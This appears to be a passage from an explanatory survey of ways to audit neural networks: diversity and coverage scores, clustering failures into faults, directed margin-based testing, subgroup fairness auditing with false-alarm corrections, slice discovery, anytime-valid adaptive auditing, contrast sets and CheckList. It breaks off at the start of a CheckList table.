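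Usman and colleagues also tested whether coverage changes when test inputs contain a hidden trigger. They trained a network on digit images, 600 of them poisoned, so that it read any digit with a small white square in the corner as a 7. They then replaced up to 10% of a test set of 1,000 ordinary digits with digits that had the square. Coverage rose in five of the 14 settings, including boundary coverage and strong activation coverage, but plain neuron coverage did not rise at any threshold. The training-range measures might help an auditor notice that some inputs put a network into an unusual state, but only if the test set already contains inputs with the trigger.

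### Counting faults instead of failures

To find out whether a diversity score predicts what a test reveals, researchers have to decide what to count. Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider the number of wrong answers a misleading measure. Fifty photographs of cows on sand would produce fifty failures of the cow-or-camel classifier, all with the same cause. Software testers call such a cause a fault and try to find as many different faults as they can. In a program, a fault is a piece of incorrect code that a programmer can point to. Because a neural network has no such piece of code, Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated the number of faults by grouping similar failures.

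The researchers first collected every image that a network misclassified in its training and test data. They described each image by its 512 VGG-16 features, its true class and the class the network gave it. They then used UMAP, an algorithm designed to reduce long lists of features to a few numbers while keeping similar items close together. Finally, they used a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN to look for places where many failures lay close together. They counted each cluster as one fault and discarded failures that belonged to none.

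They did this for six pairings of a network with a dataset. The datasets were handwritten digits, items of clothing, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. The estimates ranged from 85 to 187 faults. For example, a 12-layer network made 1,707 mistakes on the CIFAR-10 test images, and the method found 187 clusters among them. The number depends on the algorithms' settings, such as the minimum cluster size. The researchers tried several settings and chose among them using two standard scores for cluster quality and their own inspection of the clusters.

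To test whether a cluster corresponds to one fault, they retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the images in that cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15%. If the failures in a cluster shared a cause, training on most of the images should fix many of the rest. They repeated this five times for each of the ten largest clusters of two networks.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on the other clusters |
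|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The original networks scored 0% on all these images, since the clusters contain only mistakes. Any retraining would probably correct some of them, because copies of a network that differ only in their random seed disagree on many individual photographs, as D'Amour and colleagues found. The other clusters provide a baseline for this effect, and the gap of about 39 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

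The test is limited evidence of a common cause, because training on correctly labelled pictures of deer in snow will probably help with other such pictures, whatever made the network fail on them. The results do show that the same repair helps with images in one cluster, which is useful to a developer. They cover only the largest clusters, because the small ones had too few images to test.

### Whether more diverse test sets contain more faults

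To compare test sets by the number of faults they reveal, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random samples of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each sample, they calculated the diversity and coverage scores and counted how many fault clusters its failures fell into. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each score and the number of faults. This correlation is 1 if the samples rank in the same order on both measures, 0 if the two rankings have no consistent relationship and −1 if they are opposite.

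The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the five sample sizes for four of the pairings. The LeNet networks are small image classifiers.

| Network and images | Geometric diversity | Standard deviation | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.33 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.06 to 0.34 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
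| LeNet-1, digits | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.06 to 0.26 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| LeNet-4, clothing | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.18 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

Geometric diversity correlated positively with faults in all 20 cases, but the relationship is weak. With a correlation of about 0.3, the more diverse of two randomly chosen samples will contain more faults roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each correlation is also imprecise because it comes from only 60 samples, so a measured value of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5. The consistency across cases makes a real link more likely, though the cases are not independent because several use the same images.

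The coverage measures did not correlate consistently with faults. Neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation with faults in only 2 of the 20 cases. For LeNet-1, boundary coverage correlated with faults at −0.30 in samples of 100 images and at 0.32 in samples of 200. Both correlations were statistically significant, and there is no evident reason why doubling the sample size should reverse the relationship. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that, in sets of natural images, coverage correlates with neither faults nor diversity.

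This result appears to conflict with the finding that most coverage measures rise as a test set goes from one digit to ten, probably because the two studies compared different kinds of sets. A random sample of 100 digits will almost always contain all ten, so the random samples differed only in subtler ways. Coverage may be enough to identify an extremely narrow set but not to rank two ordinary ones.

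The lack of contrast between the samples also limits the finding in favour of geometric diversity. Every sample was drawn at random from a standard test set, so none was deliberately narrow or varied. The correlation does not show how many more faults the most diverse 200 images would reveal than 200 random ones, which an auditor would want to know. The researchers say that they studied only the relationship between scores and faults, not how to use the scores to select tests.

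### The same features on both sides

The study used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to group failures into faults, which could by itself create a correlation between diversity and the number of faults found. If all the test images were clustered by their VGG-16 features, a sample spread widely across those features would tend to include images from more clusters, even if the clusters had nothing to do with why the network fails.

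Aghababaeyan and colleagues raised this problem and tested for it. They applied the same clustering method to the entire test set, including the images that the network classified correctly. They then counted how many of these clusters were represented in each sample and compared this with the number of faults the sample contained. If spread alone explained the result, the two counts should rise together. Across two networks and four sample sizes, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17. Only the −0.27 was statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction to the one expected if spread explained the result. The researchers judged the problem unlikely.

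The check is reassuring but not conclusive. If the test set falls into a few large clusters, such as one for each digit, nearly every sample of a few hundred images will include images from all of them. The number of clusters covered would then hardly vary between samples, so a low correlation would be weak evidence. A more direct test would measure diversity with the features of one network and group the failures with the features of an unrelated one. If the correlation remained, shared features could not be the cause.

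### Directed testing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that diversity is the wrong goal. Testers of ordinary software want varied inputs because a bug could be anywhere in a complicated program. Wang and colleagues say that testing a classifier has the precise aim of finding inputs it misclassifies. They therefore recommend directed testing, which means choosing the inputs most likely to cause a failure, even if those inputs are similar.

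One of their scores is the margin. A classifier calculates a number for each class and chooses the class with the highest. For an image x whose correct class is i, the margin score is the highest number for any wrong class minus the number for the correct one:

max over j ≠ i of (f_j(x) − f_i(x)).

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a cow 4.0 for "cow" and 1.5 for "camel". The margin score is 1.5 − 4.0 = −2.5. If a blurred copy gets 2.2 and 2.0, its score is −0.2, so it is much closer to a mistake. A score above zero means the network has chosen the wrong class. A second score uses the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and ranks images in nearly the same order.

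To avoid labelling new pictures, Wang and colleagues altered labelled images in ways that should not change what a person sees in them. Some alterations shifted, zoomed, rotated, sheared or blurred the image, or changed its brightness or contrast. Others were distortions too slight for people to notice. For each test image, they generated many altered versions, kept the one with the highest score and altered it again, for up to five rounds.

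Slight distortions need a different method because there are far too many to try. The researchers estimated their effect from the gradient, which describes how the margin changes as each pixel changes. If Δ is a small change to the image x and g is the margin between one wrong class and the correct one, then

g(x + Δ) ≈ g(x) + Δ · ∇g(x).

Under this approximation, the most harmful distortion can be calculated directly. If no pixel may change by more than ε, this distortion moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the margin. Well-known attacks use the same calculation to make classifiers fail on images that look normal to people.

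Wang and colleagues compared their scores with four methods based on diversity. The main one, from a 2022 study, selects altered images whose activations in a middle layer differ most from those of the original. A variant uses the network's final layer. The other two were a form of neuron coverage and ATS, which selects inputs with varied patterns of likely error. One comparison used VGG, a classifier from the same family as VGG-16, on CIFAR-100, which has 10,000 test images in 100 classes. The network classified 67.73% of the unaltered images correctly and misclassified the other 3,227. The table shows the number of misclassified images for the first group of alterations, such as shifts and blurs, calculated from the reported accuracies.

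| Method of choosing alterations | After one round | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin score | 9,690 | 9,995 | 9,999 |
| Difference in the final layer | 9,523 | 9,967 | 9,977 |
| Difference in a middle layer | 9,267 | 9,908 | 9,923 |

After three rounds, all three methods had made the network fail on more than 99% of the images. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the remaining accuracy was many times lower with their scores, but this was a difference of less than one percentage point. The gap was wider in a test on handwritten digits that counted changed answers without using the correct labels. After one round, the margin score had changed LeNet-5's answer on 91.35% of the digits, compared with 70.63% for differences in a middle layer.

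The margin score also had a built-in advantage. The researchers calculated it by running the network on every altered version, and the score is above zero exactly when the network chooses a wrong class. When true labels are available, picking the version with the highest score in the first round will therefore always find a failure if any version causes one, and no other ranking of the same versions could do better. The comparison is best read as a measure of how close the diversity methods came to an exhaustive search, and they came fairly close with shifts, blurs and similar alterations.

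With slight distortions, the diversity methods rarely caused any new failures, and after three rounds the gradient-based scores were nearly ten times as effective. The comparison favored the gradient methods, which could calculate a harmful distortion while the others had to choose from 140 random ones. But the ordinary margin score, which doesn't use gradients, also did better than the diversity methods. A separate comparison of rankings supports this result. On a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random ones about 0.52, the ranking by middle-layer differences agreed with the ranking by loss at only 0.54 to 0.56 for slight distortions. In the same two comparisons, the agreement for the other alterations was 0.71 to 0.75. Small differences in activations therefore barely help predict which imperceptible change will cause a mistake.

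### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because Wang and colleagues counted misclassified inputs, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted distinct faults. Suppose an auditor applies directed testing to 100 photographs of cows on grass and finds a slight distortion that makes the classifier call each one a camel. The test has produced 100 failures but may have revealed only one fault, the classifier's sensitivity to noise. None of the photographs contains sand, so the auditor still does not know that the classifier would call an undistorted photograph of a cow on a beach a camel.

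The studies also use different definitions of diversity. Geometric diversity describes how much the inputs in a set differ from one another. Wang and colleagues' main baseline measures how far an altered image is from its original. One hundred images could all move far from their originals in the same direction and still be very alike. Wang and colleagues did not test geometric diversity, so their results do not contradict the correlations that Aghababaeyan and colleagues found.

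The methods also suit different situations. The margin score needs a label for each original image, or the network's own answer, and the auditor has to run the network many times. Geometric diversity needs neither labels nor repeated runs, so it can help an auditor with a large unlabelled collection decide which images to label. It also works with natural images, which may show conditions that blurring, rotating or zooming would not produce, such as a cow on a beach.

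The two groups largely agree on how diversity relates to the number of misclassified inputs. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no statistically significant link between diversity and the misprediction rate, the share of a sample that the network gets wrong. They suspect that repeated failures with the same cause obscured the relationship, which is one reason they counted faults.

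Repeated failures seem to be only part of the explanation. The 12-layer network gets about 17% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong, so a sample of 100 contains about 17 failures. If the 187 clusters were equal in size, those failures would fall into about 16 of them. Real clusters vary in size, which makes repeats more common, but in such small samples the number of faults should still closely follow the number of failures. In a sample of 1,000, about 171 failures would fall into about 112 equal clusters, so the two counts could diverge much more. Yet the correlation between geometric diversity and faults was 0.29 at both sizes. Diversity may also be weakly linked to the misprediction rate, but the preliminary experiments may have been too small to detect it. The researchers left those experiments out of their paper, so readers cannot compare the two results directly.

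Wang and colleagues note that a test set drawn from only one subgroup would hide a network's poor performance on others, and that well-designed diversity measures could help expose such bias. This problem arose in the X-ray studies, where the failures that mattered most were concentrated in patients without a chest drain. Directed testing would help there only if the auditor already had scans of such patients.

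### Combining diversity with likely failures

An auditor can look for inputs that are both varied and likely to make the network fail. Without labels, the auditor has to estimate this likelihood indirectly, for example from the network's uncertainty. Classifiers usually turn their outputs into a probability for each class, and one common measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For two classes, this is 0.5 if the network gives each a probability of 50%, and about 0.02 if it gives one 99%.

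Suppose the auditor can afford to label two of these four photographs.

| Photograph | Probability of "cow" | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred cow on grass | 50% | 0.50 |
| The next frame from the same camera | 50% | 0.50 |
| Blurred camel on sand | 30% | 0.42 |
| Clear cow on grass | 99% | 0.02 |

Choosing by uncertainty alone selects the two blurred frames of the same cow, and the second frame adds almost nothing. Choosing by diversity alone might select the camel and the clear cow, although the network is very likely to be right about the clear cow. Using both criteria selects the camel and one of the blurred frames.

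*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* (Aghababaeyan, 2024) presents DeepGD as a way to reduce labelling costs. DeepGD applies this idea to larger collections, combining geometric diversity with the network's uncertainty. It searches for selections using NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, which starts with many possible selections, mixes and alters them, and keeps the best. Since there are two goals, NSGA-II favours selections that no other selection beats on both. Aghababaeyan evaluated DeepGD with selections of 100, 300 and 500 images. ATS also combines diversity and uncertainty, since it prefers inputs that have varied patterns of likely error and about which the network is uncertain.

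Uncertainty is a poor way to find failures that a network makes with confidence, and shortcuts can cause such failures. A classifier that relies on the ground may give a clear photograph of a cow on sand a 99% probability of being a camel. An uncertainty ranking would place that photograph among the easiest in the collection. The diversity score could still bring it into the selection, provided the features the auditor uses distinguish sand from grass.

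## Why varied test data makes an audit larger and harder

Once an auditor has collected varied inputs, the next step is to compare the network's accuracy on different subgroups. Each subgroup contains only part of the test set, so its accuracy is harder to estimate than the overall figure. The standard error describes how far a measured accuracy typically lies from the true one. For a true accuracy p and n independently drawn inputs, it is

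√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a network is 90% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from 1,000 test inputs has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If the auditor splits those inputs into 20 subgroups of 50, the standard error for each subgroup is about 4.2 points, so a network that scores 84% on one subgroup may well have a true accuracy of 90% on it. To get the original precision in every subgroup, the auditor needs 1,000 labelled inputs in each, or 20,000 in total.

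Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a photograph shows grass or was taken at night, give testers 20 subgroups to compare if they take each attribute separately, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if they compare every combination. A test set of 1,000 photographs has less than one per combination on average, and collecting 1,000 of each would require more than a million labeled photographs. Testers can cover many combinations with few inputs, but one photograph of a combination is weak evidence of the network's accuracy on it.

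### False alarms

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time in every subgroup, and the auditor flags any subgroup of 50 photographs with ten or more mistakes. The classifier makes an average of five mistakes per subgroup, and the chance of ten or more is about 2.5%. With 20 subgroups, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39%. With 1,024 subgroups, the auditor should expect about 25 false alarms.

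The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 20 subgroups, the auditor allows each a 0.25% chance. This raises the number of mistakes needed to flag a subgroup, so the auditor misses more subgroups that really are worse. The last column of the table gives the chance of flagging a subgroup of 50 in which the classifier's true accuracy is only 75%.

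| Subgroups compared | Mistakes needed for a flag | Chance of flagging the weak subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84% |
| 20 | 13 | 49% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 16% |

An auditor can make up for the loss by labeling more inputs. To have an 80% chance of catching a weak subgroup, an auditor who compares 20 subgroups needs roughly twice as many inputs in each as an auditor who checks only one. With 1,024 subgroups, the auditor needs between three and four times as many. The auditor can also look for suspicious subgroups in one part of the data and check only those on fresh data. The correction then has to cover only the few subgroups being rechecked.

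No correction helps if the auditor allows every possible subgroup. Any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on the subgroup of inputs it got wrong, so finding that subgroup gives the auditor no new information. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) therefore limits the search to subgroups that fairly simple rules can describe, such as combinations of recorded attributes.

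### Searching combinations of attributes

Checking one attribute at a time takes less work, but it can miss a problem completely. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the classifier accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black applicants and half of the white applicants. Likewise, the cow-or-camel classifier's accuracy on the balanced test set is 50% on cows, on camels, on grass and on sand.

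Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. For example, a subgroup with 20% of the applicants and an acceptance rate 30 percentage points above the overall rate scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The auditor has to find a subgroup with a score above some limit, if one exists.

Labels are not the main obstacle under this measure. Each person belongs to many overlapping subgroups, so one label helps with many estimates. Kearns and colleagues note that with d yes-or-no attributes, the data needed grows only in proportion to d, although the number of subgroups grows as 2^d. This is partly because the measure gives small subgroups very little weight. A subgroup containing 1 in 1,024 applicants cannot score above 0.001, however badly the classifier treats it. An auditor who cares about rare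 subgroups still needs enough labels from each.

Computing time is the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues show that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In this problem, a learning program receives labelled examples and a family of rules, such as all combinations of yes-or-no attributes. If some rule in the family predicts the labels with an error of at most 1/2 − ε, the program must, with high probability, find one with an error of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ is positive but may be smaller than ε. The learning is "weak" because the rule only has to do better than random guessing, and "agnostic" because the program can't assume that any rule fits the labels perfectly.

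An auditor can turn an audit into a learning problem by using the classifier's decisions as the labels. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants, but 80% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the applicants. It must then accept 42.5% of everyone else. A rule that predicts "accepted" for members of the subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else is right 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 57.5% = 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Kearns and colleagues prove that, conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a subgroup that the classifier treats differently, though the gap may shrink in the conversion.

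Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple families of rules. Under standard assumptions in computer science, this means that some populations cannot be audited by any algorithm in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But the audit can still be practical for a particular dataset. With ten attributes, a computer can try every combination. With more, ordinary learning methods often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case, and any method that solves the learning problem on a particular dataset can also audit it. However, a search with these methods may miss something, so the auditor loses the guarantee that finding nothing means there is nothing to find.

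Kearns and colleagues also built a practical algorithm that trains a fair classifier through a game between two programs, an Auditor and a Learner. In each round, the Auditor looks for the subgroup that the classifiers so far have treated most unfairly, and the Learner trains a new classifier with a penalty for unfairness to the subgroups found. Both programs use linear regression, which is fast but not guaranteed to find the best answer. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

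The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. The Auditor could define subgroups using 18 attributes, mostly about race, and compared how often the classifier wrongly predicted high crime. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from 21% error with no unfairness the Auditor could find to 12% error with an unfairness score of 0.025. Always predicting low crime would give an error of about 30%. These figures come from the training data, so they do not show how well the classifiers would do on new communities. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) followed up with tests on four datasets, where the algorithm again settled quickly. Classifiers trained to be fair only on single attributes were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

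### Subgroups that nobody has named

These searches need recorded attributes, which most photographs don't have. Methods known as slice discovery or blindspot discovery look for failing subgroups without using such attributes. Like the clustering of X-rays in the study of hidden stratification, they typically group images by a network's activations, and a person then works out what the images in each group have in common. Many also use the network's errors to form the groups.

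*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot. This method compresses the activations just before the network's final layer to two numbers per image, adds the network's confidence in the correct class as a third, and groups the images with a standard clustering algorithm. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so that large clusters with many mistakes come first.

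Such methods are hard to test on ordinary networks because nobody has a complete list of a network's failing subgroups. The team therefore created SpotCheck, which plants the failures. It generates simple pictures of shapes and trains a network to detect whether each contains a square. Training pictures with chosen combinations of features, such as a square and a blue circle, have the wrong labels, so the network learns to fail on them. The experiments used 100 networks with one to three planted blindspots each, and each blindspot was defined by five to seven features. The networks were about 99% accurate on pictures outside the blindspots and almost always wrong on those inside.

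A method could return up to ten groups of images. The researchers matched a group to a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's images came from it. They counted the blindspot as found if its matching groups together contained at least 80% of its images. In another test, on photographs from COCO, a large public collection, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Blindspots found, shapes | Groups matching no blindspot, shapes | Blindspots found, photographs |
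|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The second column leaves out networks for which a method found no blindspots. The researchers could not calculate this column for photographs, because a network trained on photographs may have natural blindspots besides the planted ones. The best method missed about half of the planted blindspots in photographs, even though the criteria were easier.

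All four methods found a smaller share of the blindspots when a network had more of them, partly because they tended to merge several blindspots into one group. Most also did worse on narrow blindspots, such as "elephants with people" in the photographs, than on broad ones such as "zebras". Every method did worse on blindspots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Results also depended on the methods' settings, which an auditor has no good way to choose without already knowing the blindspots. Natural failures may be even harder to find, since networks rarely get every member of a subgroup wrong.

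### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Later comparisons have not agreed on the best method. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested a new method on 886 public settings with known failing subgroups. The new method usually came first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and then PlaneSpot, which had ranked first in the earlier comparison. In Plumb and colleagues' tests on photographs, Domino also beat PlaneSpot when a network had a single broad blindspot, so the ranking seems to depend on which failures the researchers plant. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that the field has no standard way to evaluate these methods.

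Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good result. Plumb and colleagues require a method to recover most of a failing subgroup. *CB-SLICE* (2026) instead prioritizes groups whose images all come from the same failing subgroup, even if they cover only part of it, because a broad subgroup such as men with blond hair may contain several distinct failure modes.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can use the groups to work out where a network fails. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the network's mistakes. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs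 was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the same kind of object in general.

The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. The researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching photographs for the rest.

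A description that fits the photographs well can still be wrong. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of those methods' groups. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and a person who sees them would conclude that the network always fails on such photographs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends treating the groups as a source of hypotheses, and presents a tool that tests a hypothesis by looking for every example that fits it.

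Checking takes more labels, and more than one person may have to look at each group because people can describe the same group differently. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, three students looked at each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

### Pooling information across subgroups

One way to need fewer labels is to use the results from all subgroups to improve the estimate for each. Suppose 20 subgroups have an average accuracy of 90%, and their true accuracies typically differ from this by 3 percentage points. With 50 inputs in each, the standard error is 4.2 points, so most of the variation in the measured scores is noise. A pooled estimate therefore moves each score towards the average. If τ is the spread of the true accuracies and σ is the standard error, the usual formula keeps this fraction of the measured gap:

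τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here the fraction is 9/(9 + 18), or one third. A subgroup that scored 78%, 12 points below the average, gets an estimate of 86%. The typical error of the estimates falls from 4.2 points to about 2.4. Without pooling, this precision would take 150 labels per subgroup.

However, pooling also moves the scores of subgroups that really are unusual. If the network's true accuracy on one subgroup is 60%, the pooled estimate will be about 80% on average. An auditor who relies on it could miss a failure the audit was meant to find.

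An auditor can also pool by attribute, estimating how much each one raises or lowers accuracy. With ten attributes, the auditor estimates ten effects instead of 1,024 accuracies. But if the auditor assumes the effects add up, the estimates will miss failures that occur only in certain combinations. In the balanced set of cows and camels, neither the animal nor the ground changes accuracy on its own, so this method would predict 50% accuracy for all four pairings.

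### Choosing the next test from earlier results

Auditors can also label fewer inputs by choosing the ones that look informative. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mistakes in detecting toxic comments. The program repeatedly selected the mistakes it was least certain about, and an annotator labeled whether each one belonged to a particular failing subgroup. For several subgroups, the program reached competitive accuracy with 2 to 10% of the available labels.

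Choosing tests as the audit proceeds violates an assumption of ordinary significance tests, which is that the auditor decided on the sample in advance. An auditor who checks for significance after every answer, and stops at the first positive result, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a method that lets the auditor change plans and stop at any time. They define a failure mode, whatever its cause, as any subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of the inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q.

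The method tests two hypotheses at once:

- **The model's null hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. If the auditor rejects it, the system has failed the audit.
- **The auditor's null hypothesis** is that, by test number m at the latest, the auditor's strategy will be choosing only subgroups with an average score below q. If the auditor rejects it, the system has passed this particular audit.

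To test the model's null, the auditor makes a series of bets that the system will do badly. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that the accuracy on the chosen subgroup is 60%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. If the true accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71, which is 1, so the auditor breaks even on average. At higher accuracies, the auditor loses on average. If no failure mode exists, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. Five wrong answers out of ten would bring the stake to about 24, enough to reject the model's null at the usual 5% level.

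The auditor can bet against a different subgroup each time without correcting for the number of subgroups, because all the bets share one stake. But the auditor learns less, because rejecting the model's null hypothesis shows only that some subgroup falls below the threshold. The test does not necessarily identify the worst subgroup or estimate its accuracy.

The most effective version of the method adjusts each bet to the results so far. It also divides the initial stake among series of bets that start at different times, so the auditor does not lose the whole stake before learning where to look.

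The test of the auditor's null hypothesis starts only at test number m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because a strategy that has found nothing might still succeed before the deadline. Running both tests together keeps the chance of a false conclusion at 5%, since the two null hypotheses cannot both be true.

Passing the audit shows that a system is sound in general only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any existing failure mode, and only as m grows without limit. A weak auditor can pass a bad system, and strategies fixed in advance often did in the experiments.

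Zhou and colleagues tested the method with an automated auditor that trained small neural networks to predict where the system would fail, and retrained them after each label. This is also a form of pooling, since each label affects the predictions for similar inputs. The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions, simulated right and wrong answers, and a threshold of 85%. The simulated system did badly on chemistry, and the adaptive auditor detected this failure more often than the fixed strategies did. Given the failure's location in advance, an auditor needed only 15 to 25 labels. None of the methods falsely reported a failure mode when the researchers simulated a system without one.

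This was a fairly easy test, because chemistry made up 42% of the questions. In the most severe setting, accuracy on chemistry was at most 40%, so overall accuracy could not exceed 75%, and an ordinary random sample would have revealed a problem. The guarantee also assumes that the auditor draws each input at random from a large enough subgroup. The paper's appendix instead describes an auditor that usually picks the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy, which could make a rare failure look more widespread.

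The second experiment used a real system, in which a language model extracted information such as housing problems from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The auditor did not know any category's accuracy in advance, yet it sampled the less accurate ones much more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. 11 of the 28 categories fell below the 83% threshold, so failures were again common. A further test on bird photographs, with simulated errors concentrated in 18 black species out of 200, gave similar results.

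An auditor without a collection of real inputs has to write or generate test inputs. Zhou and colleagues caution that the audit's conclusions then apply to that mix of inputs. A failure mode the auditor finds may be rarer than ε in actual use, and a system that passes may still fail on inputs the generator rarely produces.

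## Building varied tests whose failures can be traced to a cause

An auditor who makes test inputs, rather than collecting them, can control exactly how they differ, which helps to explain failures. Suppose the cow-or-camel classifier recognises a cow photographed on grass at noon, but mislabels a different cow photographed on sand at dusk with another camera. The animal, the ground, the light and the camera have all changed, so any of them could have caused the mistake, alone or together.

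To find the cause of a failure, the auditor can photograph the same cow on grass and on sand, with the same camera in the same light. If the network's answer changes, the ground caused the change, at least for that cow in that light. Repeating the comparison with other cows and other light shows how widely the result holds. Collecting varied photographs is still better for finding unexpected failures, because a controlled comparison tests only the factor the auditor chose to change.

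### Small edits that change the right answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use controlled comparisons to test language models. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test input, most of which have a different right answer from the original. People who know the task well build it in four steps:

1. List the abilities that the test should measure, such as counting.
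2. Draw ordinary inputs from an existing test set.
3. Make small edits to each input that target one of these abilities and usually change the right answer.
4. Label the edited versions and check whether the model gets all of them right, along with the original.

One task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One sentence correctly says that two similarly-colored chow dogs in similar poses are face to face in one image. Changing "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes it false. A model that wrongly judges only the "three" version to be true probably has trouble with counting.

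Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten test datasets. In the table, consistency is the share of contrast sets on which the model got every version right. The scores for the paragraph questions include partial credit.

| Task | Original inputs | Edited inputs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews as positive or negative | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Judging sentences about two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
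| Answering questions about numbers in a paragraph | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Working out which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Across the ten collections, the models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited inputs. To check whether the edits had made the tasks harder, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, leaving out anyone who had written the examples. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 for the models. The largest human drop was on a test of identifying who or what a passage refers to, where the model lost 15.1 points, so added difficulty may explain a good part of the model's drop.

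Low consistency can come from independent mistakes as well as from a shortcut. The photograph task has about two edits per set, so a model with these scores would get roughly 27% of the sets entirely right if its mistakes were independent. The actual figure was 30.1%. The phrase task gives better evidence of a shortcut. In "get a job at the earliest opportunity", the last phrase goes with "get", but in "get a job at House of Pies", it goes with "job". Independent mistakes would give a consistency of about 30%, but the actual figure was 17.3%. If each sentence has one phrase to place, the model got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of the pairs. A model that makes the same choice whatever the phrase contains would produce this pattern.

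Recording the purpose of each edit helps to trace failures. On the paragraph questions, the model scored 47.3% when the edit changed the order of events and 67.5% when it added a step of reasoning. Some edits change too much at once to trace a failure to its cause. In one film review, the editor changed the descriptions of the premise, the jokes and the film's connection with its audience, so a wrong answer would not show which phrase the model had misread.

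Most edits took one to three minutes, but edits for the phrase task took about 15. Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets can show that a model has learned a wrong rule, but a model that passes may still have learned one, because nobody can label every input close to the original.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language models one ability at a time. Testers list abilities, such as handling negation, names or spelling mistakes, and try to write three types of test for each. The examples below come from a test of Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

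| Type of test | Example | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
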